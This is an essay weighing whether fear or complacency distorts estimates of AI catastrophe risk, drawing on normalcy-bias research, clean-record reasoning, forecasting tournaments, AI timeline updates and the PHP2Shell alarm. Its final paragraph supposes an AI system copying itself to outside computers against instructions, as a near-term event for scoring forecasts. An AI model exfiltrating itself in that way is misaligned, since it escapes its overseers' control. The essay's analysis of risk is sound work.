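Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call description and experience two "powerful but imperfect teachers of risk". If the laboratory pattern holds for AI, people who know AI from daily, harmless use may give too little weight to a catastrophe, while people who know it from written arguments may give too much. None of those experiments involved AI, so this is an inference.

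Some evidence supports the part of this claim about readers. In the 1970s, scientists working on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, told the public about a remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. Slovic and colleagues report that leaders in the field soon regretted this, because the scariest speculations got the most publicity. They attribute such reactions to availability, one of the biases that Pinker blames for inflated estimates.

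A description can also get people to prepare for something they have never seen. In March 2012, new Japanese government estimates led the town of Kuroshio to expect the country's largest tsunami. Nakano, Takahara and Miyamae studied newspaper articles about the town and argue that the enormous scale of the predicted disaster radically changed local preparations. They call this the "Noah's Ark effect". But people in Kuroshio may have prepared because the tsunami would be so destructive, without thinking it was likely.

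The comparison between readers and gamblers has a weakness, though, because the students in Haifa read the true odds, while essays on AI risk give disputed odds or none. Some of these essays argue that the danger is tiny. Someone who has read only Pinker has also learned about AI from a description, but the experiments give no reason to expect them to overestimate the risk.

Chatbot users may differ from the bad drivers Slovic and colleagues describe, who speed and tailgate on trip after trip without a crash and take this as proof of their skill. Each trip carries some risk of a crash, so a driver who made enough of them would learn the truth. But someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may not be running any risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would take a much more capable system, even a million harmless conversations with current chatbots are little evidence of how likely one is. The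 few small studies of how chatting with an AI affects people's attitudes also haven't shown that users find such conversations reassuring.

### Is normalcy bias a real bias?

Normalcy bias is another proposed reason for complacency, besides lack of experience. Popular accounts give similar figures for how common it is, but they describe different reactions. According to Gizmodo's *The Frozen Calm of Normalcy Bias*, about 70% of people in a disaster show it by refusing to believe that the emergency is happening. The Japanese Red Cross Society's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* gives a figure of 70 to 80%, but for people who are stunned and don't know how to respond. Someone who is stunned may still believe that the emergency is happening.

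Researchers often use normalcy bias to explain behaviour they have already observed. Miyamura and Tanaka (2016), in *Analysis of Change of Disaster Prevention Awareness in Hidaka City, Hokkaido*, compared answers about evacuation from just after Japan's 2011 earthquake with answers from 2014, and blamed normalcy bias for holding residents back. Kinsey, Gwynne and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Biases Within Decision Making During Fire Evacuations*, searched existing research for biases that may affect people escaping a fire. They sensibly wanted engineers to consider these biases when designing buildings, but they listed biases that might matter without measuring any of them.

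Researchers use "risk perception" in two senses. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes definitions based on expected harm from those based on feeling. So a finding that slow evacuees perceived little risk could mean that they thought a fire was improbable, or only that they didn't feel afraid.

Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, makes a more radical objection, arguing that the bias develops after an alert, when people try to make sense of what happened, and is not strong while they are facing it. He still accepts that the idea is central to disaster psychology and has helped researchers identify overly optimistic decisions.

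Hindsight makes it plausible that people underrate disasters that have never happened. Nobody accuses a person of normalcy bias for ignoring an alarm that turned out to be false. Yudkowsky gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal stiffened in the cold. Earlier warning signs about the seals look decisive in retrospect, but to prevent the accident by heeding warnings, engineers would have had to act on every sign that seemed equally serious at the time.

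People may delay after a warning for at least three reasons, and only the first involves a mistaken probability. They may think the danger is less likely than the evidence suggests. They may be looking for confirmation before they do something expensive or disruptive. Or they may have heard many false alarms and be discounting this one by the right amount.

An invented example shows how an accurate person could still delay. Suppose 2% of the alarms in an office signal a real fire. Leaving for a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. Checking first does 0.1 units of harm, plus another 20 if there is a fire, because the person gets out later. The expected harm is then:

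- leaving at once: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98
- checking first: 0.1 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.5

Checking is the better choice, though an observer might call it normalcy bias. If the probability of a fire were still 2% but delay in a real fire did 60 units of harm instead of 20, checking would do 1.3 units of expected harm, more than leaving at once would do, so the person should leave immediately.

To separate the explanations, researchers could run fire drills that vary how many false alarms people have heard and how easily they can check for a fire, and ask them during the drill how likely they think a fire is. Someone who is waiting for confirmation should leave as soon as a colleague reports smoke. Someone who is discounting false alarms should leave faster in a building where alarms are usually real. If people give probabilities well below the share of the building's past alarms that were real, they are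 underestimating the danger.

The evidence from COVID-19 is thin, although the pandemic looks like a good test on a larger scale. Toyama and Nagamine (2022), in *Is There a Normality Bias in the Spread of COVID-19*, surveyed 710 adults in Tokyo and concluded that normality bias can occur even in a crisis as long as a pandemic. But their survey covered how people perceived the disease and behaved during the pandemic, so it can't show whether people had underestimated the chance of a pandemic beforehand. The same limitation applies to the finding that people early in the pandemic thought they were less likely than others to catch the virus.

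In January 2020, people who expected the new virus to fizzle out also had some reason to. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had ended with fewer than 800 known deaths, and the swine flu of 2009 had been milder than many had feared. By the middle of March, when hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing, those precedents were a poor reason to dismiss the virus. There was also a precedent for a deadly pandemic, the influenza that killed tens of millions of people from 1918. Like the flood-plain residents, those who dismissed COVID-19 were relying on recent experience over older history.

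People do delay after warnings, but the research gives little support for a distinct bias that makes them underestimate probabilities, so the supposed bias is a weak reason to raise estimates of AI risk. The office alarm example does suggest asking anyone who wants to wait for clearer signs of danger from AI how much harm waiting would do if the danger is real.

### What a clean record is worth

An event may never have happened because it is impossible or very rare. Someone who lowers their estimate of AI risk because AI has never caused a catastrophe is therefore using real evidence, but they still have to decide how much to lower it.

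Suppose AI has either a 10% or a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and no such catastrophe has followed. The chance of four safe years is 66% (0.9⁴) if the annual risk is 10%, and 99.6% if it is 0.1%. Four safe years are therefore about 1.5 times as likely under the lower risk. Someone who had thought the two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 60%.

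Counting from 1956, when AI became a field of research, would give 70 safe years and favour the safer possibility by about 1,500 to 1. But hardly anyone believes a chess program from the 1950s could have destroyed humanity. Those years would have been safe however dangerous today's AI is, so they are no evidence either way. The same may be true of the past four years, if only systems more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe.

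A technology that keeps changing also makes its own record less relevant. Suppose each year's experience counts half as much as the next year's, because the newer systems are so different. The latest year counts in full, the one before it counts as half a year, the one before that as a quarter, and so on. The total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2.

The clean record never counts as more than two years of evidence, however long it gets. In the example above, two years would favour the safer possibility by only about 1.2 to 1. Nobody knows whether a half is the right fraction for AI. For aircraft, the record is far stronger evidence because they change slowly and make millions of flights a year.

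Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of trusting a short record with an investment that has a 98% chance of earning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. It loses $10.20 on average, yet an investor has about a two in three chance of 20 gains in a row. He also gives the real example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included two Nobel laureates. In 1998 the markets behaved in a way that was unprecedented and had a negligible probability under the fund's historical model, and the fund lost more than $500 million in a single day.

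Safety measures can also make a record misleading. Yudkowsky cites research from 1978 which found that dams and levees make floods less frequent, but that people then take fewer precautions. The floods that still happen do so much more damage that the average yearly damage goes up. AI developers likewise fix many of the small failures that users notice. If people respond by trusting AI with more important work, accidents could become rarer while the worst possible accident gets worse.

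Extinction raises a further problem, because anyone around to check the record will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the danger was large or small. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence that the danger is small. The problem is less serious for smaller disasters. If AI catastrophes usually came after lesser AI disasters, a long period without those lesser disasters would be reassuring.

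Something with no history of its own may still belong to a group that has one. A new dam has never failed, but Slovic and colleagues report that about one in 300 fails when engineers first fill the reservoir. Engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for new dams. A congressional committee blamed the 1976 collapse of Idaho's Teton Dam on engineers who were certain they had solved its problems.

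People disagree about which past cases to compare AI with. It can be grouped with other new technologies, including many that never came close to killing everyone. Because it may become more capable than humans and compete with them, it can also be grouped with cases in which a more capable species drove out another, where the record is much worse. A third group is past warnings about technology, which have their own track record.

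The lack of a precedent is therefore a reason to lower an estimate somewhat, but not to dismiss the risk. Lowering it from 1% to one in a million would take evidence that favours safety by about 10,000 to 1. In the example above, four years without a disaster favour safety by at most 1.5 to 1, so almost all of the support for the lower estimate would have to come from an argument about how AI works and what its makers can control.

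## How AI forecasts and earlier warnings turned out

If fear makes people overestimate the danger from AI, or complacency makes them underestimate it, their old forecasts might show which error is more common. We can now check some of those forecasts, but we should score predictions about what AI would be able to do separately from predictions about how much harm it would cause. Someone who wrongly expected slow progress could still have been right that AI would do little damage.

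### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in four stages from June to October 2022. According to its report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics took part. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

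*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median specialist put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Months of discussion moved neither side much.

Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* sets out the scores. On AI, these are the probabilities each group had given to what actually happened:

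| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying each column would give the experts' forecasts a lead of about 65 to 1. But AI improving faster than people expected could explain all four. If the results always occurred together, they would count as one piece of evidence, and the lead would be less than 4 to 1.

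The superforecasters did better on other questions, and over all 38 the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of each bias argument. If general alarm had produced the high estimates of AI risk, or general complacency the low ones, the people who gave those estimates should have made worse forecasts on other subjects too. The evidence is weak because the questions covered subjects that don't frighten people, such as benchmark scores and the price of hydrogen.

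The forecasters who underestimated AI also overestimated green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So their mistake about AI didn't come from a general reluctance to believe that technology would advance.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that predicted no change. The formula did fairly well, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Its assumption sounds like normalcy bias but was reasonable for these questions, though it would have failed on the AI benchmarks.

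### Forecasts that came too early

People have also expected AI to advance much faster than it did. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) still tracks that forecast, with a 2021 deadline. Hospitals kept training radiologists well after 2021.

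A smaller miss concerns AI progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen fairly strong arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have let AI complete half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours by August. Progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, but there was no very large jump.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. They moved those medians even later during 2025.

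The forecast dates then moved closer again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI more useful to a leading company than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence.

Less than three months later, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This surprised them, because in August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.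 All of the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

Even people known for expecting fast progress seem to have underestimated it. But the surprise rests on one uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were only 1.3, in which case AI would have contributed a factor of about 1.2. The new forecasts for 2027 also can't be checked yet, and the fact that forecasters changed their minds doesn't show that their new forecasts are right.

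### What faster progress does to a risk estimate

An error about AI's progress matters to anyone whose estimate of the danger depended on it. The institute's 2026 panel of experts gave median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both figures, treats them as the only two cases, and thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. Their overall estimate is

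0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

If the benchmark results persuade them to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, their estimate becomes 6.8%.

This correction has a direction and a rough size, unlike the corrections for evolved fear and complacency. It applies only to people who expected slow progress and have not already changed their minds. The specialists who gave higher estimates in 2022 may have expected faster progress all along. Someone who thinks highly capable AI would be safe has no reason to make the correction either.

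### Dangers predicted for a date

Forecasts of harm are harder to score, because people who warn of a danger rarely give a probability or say what would count as being right. Many people warned, for example, that fake images, video and audio made with AI would deceive voters on a large scale in the 2024 elections. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years.

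The same month, an automated phone call imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. But after the year's main elections, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about politics and social issues that its fact-checkers had rated. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers don't see private messages. Even so, the flood of effective fakes that people had feared does not seem to have come.

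The warnings may have contributed to that outcome. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests to make images of the candidates in the month before the American election, though nobody knows how many of those images would have deceived anyone.

Anyone who scores only past predictions will also find plenty of false alarms and no misses, because a harm that nobody predicted isn't counted. A fairer method would start from the harms that happened and check who expected them. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) writes that many people in computer security did not expect AI to find and exploit software flaws so quickly. In 2024, researchers found several bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. They thought the bugs were impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, a security team working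 with AI built working attacks.

### The PHP alarm of October 2026

That mistake led to an alarm that some people now consider a mistake of the opposite kind. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run malicious code on a server without logging in. Major websites limited access while they updated, and the security company Malwarebytes suggested taking affected services offline until they were patched, in a warning quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026).

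Five days later, on 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that the feared wave of attacks had not arrived. One laboratory's monitoring network, which included decoy servers, had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. Attacks had succeeded against another researcher's decoys, but he had deliberately made those easy to break into. There were no confirmed public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation.

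Such reports soon followed, though on a small scale. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. Two days later, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had still not broken into any site running WordPress, the popular website software. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a "real emergency or mass hysteria".

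There is a good case that the warning worked. Whittaker, who admits expecting mass hacks, credits months of confidential preparation, during which PHP's maintainers got fixes to the biggest web hosts before announcing the flaws. On the day of the announcement, Stewart (2026) told customers of one large host, in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, that they didn't need to do anything. The announcement then led to what Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, calls "mass patching worldwide".

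There is also a good case that the danger was smaller than it sounded. Luitjes (2026), in *I want my Wednesday back*, argues that an attacker would have to guess the exact software version and setup of each server. This could take days of attempts against a busy site, and the owner would probably notice. Luitjes agrees that people should install the fixes quickly, but objects to security vendors who told everyone to do so within 15 minutes.

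Unpatched servers help to separate these explanations. If patching alone had prevented the wave, attackers should have broken into large numbers of them. According to Arghire, the flaws potentially affected more than 22.6 million exposed systems, yet there were few known break-ins. That suggests the difficulty of the attack was a large part of why the wave didn't happen. The evidence isn't conclusive, because protecting the largest hosts also gave attackers less reason to develop a better method. The answer could also change, since one security company had built a much more reliable attack by late October and kept it private.

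There was some reason to expect a wave of attacks. In July, *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* (Constantin, 2026) had reported mass attacks on two flaws that AI had helped people find and write exploits for, even though fixes were available. The prediction of mass attacks on PHP within minutes was wrong, but the weaker claim that attackers could exploit the flaws was right. Many arguments about whether an alarm was false depend on which of these claims people remember.

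### How a useful warning comes to look false

Warnings that prevent disasters can make experts seem much less accurate than they were. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 50 concern real threats. People act on all of them, and their precautions stop 40 of the 50 disasters. An observer who counts a warning as correct only if disaster follows will find 10 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, and will conclude that the experts were right 10% of the time instead of 50%.

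People can abuse this argument by crediting those who warned of a disaster whenever it doesn't happen. The remedy is to look for places where nobody took the precaution. The Y2K scare, which Pinker treats as a delusion, is an example. Programmers had spent years correcting faulty dates in software, so the lack of chaos on 1 January 2000 doesn't prove him right. The scarcity of serious failures in countries that had prepared much less is better evidence for his view.

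Researchers can't compare a world that heeded warnings of AI extinction with one that ignored them. They could still compare AI companies that take a precaution with companies that don't, to see whether smaller failures of the same kind are more common without it.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001, the European Environment Agency published case studies of real dangers that authorities had ignored for too long. Critics of regulation often say that governments make the opposite mistake and overreact to imaginary dangers, but when the editors asked industry for examples, they got none they considered suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had described as an overreaction.

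They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a compulsory label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They took this phrase from a scale used by climate scientists, on which it means 67% to 95%.

Only four of the 88 cases passed:

- In 1971, American officials had farmers plant extra corn because they expected a crop disease to return.
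- In 1976, the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977, the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- American regulators were reluctant to allow irradiation of food, which kills germs.

Hansen and Tickner judged the risk to be real in about a third of the cases. Acid rain, for example, had harmed some mountain forests. They called another third undecided, including the health effects of using a mobile phone for more than ten years. The rest did not qualify as false positives for other reasons, such as regulators never having acted. Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced".

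The undecided cases make that conclusion uncertain. Among the settled cases, roughly 29 risks were real and four were not, so about 12% were false alarms. That share would fall to about 6% if every undecided risk turned out to be real, and rise to about 53% if none did.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the audit for classifying risks as real too easily. For example, he wrote that it treated deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such rules could label even a nonexistent risk as real. The Scientific Alliance, a campaign group whose review appears on Cambridge Network, objected that an alarm can't count as false until a government acts on it, and that "high confidence" is a subjective judgement.

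Hansen and Tickner's requirement for official action is sensible for studying whether governments regulate too much, but it doesn't help us decide whether people are too easily frightened. They left out the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no authority ever restricted the vaccine. But many British parents believed the claim and refused the vaccine for their children, so for a test of human judgement it was a false alarm.

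The 88 cases are accusations of overreaction, and the cases in the 2001 volume were chosen because authorities had reacted too slowly, so comparing the two collections can't show which mistake is more common. That would require listing warnings before anyone knew the outcomes and following them all.

The swine flu case shows how reasonable people can raise a false alarm. In January 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and as far as officials knew, a major epidemic had followed every new strain. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines, and about 40 million Americans, a fifth of the population, were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and vaccination probably wasn't the reason, because so few people took part.

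The previous two flu pandemics had cost the American economy $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have entirely prevented a similar loss, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 2% to 3.5%. This threshold is lower if we count the lives a pandemic would take, and higher if we count the deaths the vaccination programme caused or allow for the vaccine not working perfectly. The programme was a false positive, but officials may have been right to act on what they knew in March 1976. One adviser suggested a cheaper option, making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but others thought distribution would then take too long.

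### Could anyone score an estimate of extinction?

None of these results directly tests whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the specialists' 3% is the better estimate of extinction from AI by 2100. Nobody could compare the forecasts after an extinction, and humanity's survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1, because they gave it a probability of 99.62% and the specialists gave it 97%.

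Questions about the nearer future can separate forecasters much better. The institute will score its next set of tournament questions in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by about 1.1 to 1. The institute also wants to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ from those who forecast badly in their views on long-term risks. The AI Futures Project's forecasts can be checked sooner, because it expects AI to outperform the best human researchers during 2027.

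These questions are mostly about capability. To learn about danger, forecasters who disagree about extinction would have to agree in advance on nearer events that one of them considers likely and the other unlikely. An event they considered equally likely would not help a reader choose between them. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction at 20% and another at 0.5%. Suppose also that the first gives a 60% chance that by 2029 a company will catch one of its AI systems copying itself to outside computers against instructions, and the second gives it 10%. A reader who found both forecasters equally credible would begin with an extinction estimate of about 10%. If a company catches such a system, the reader should give the first forecaster six times as much weight as the second, which raises the estimate to about 17%. If 2029 ends without a case, the estimate should fall to about 6.5%.
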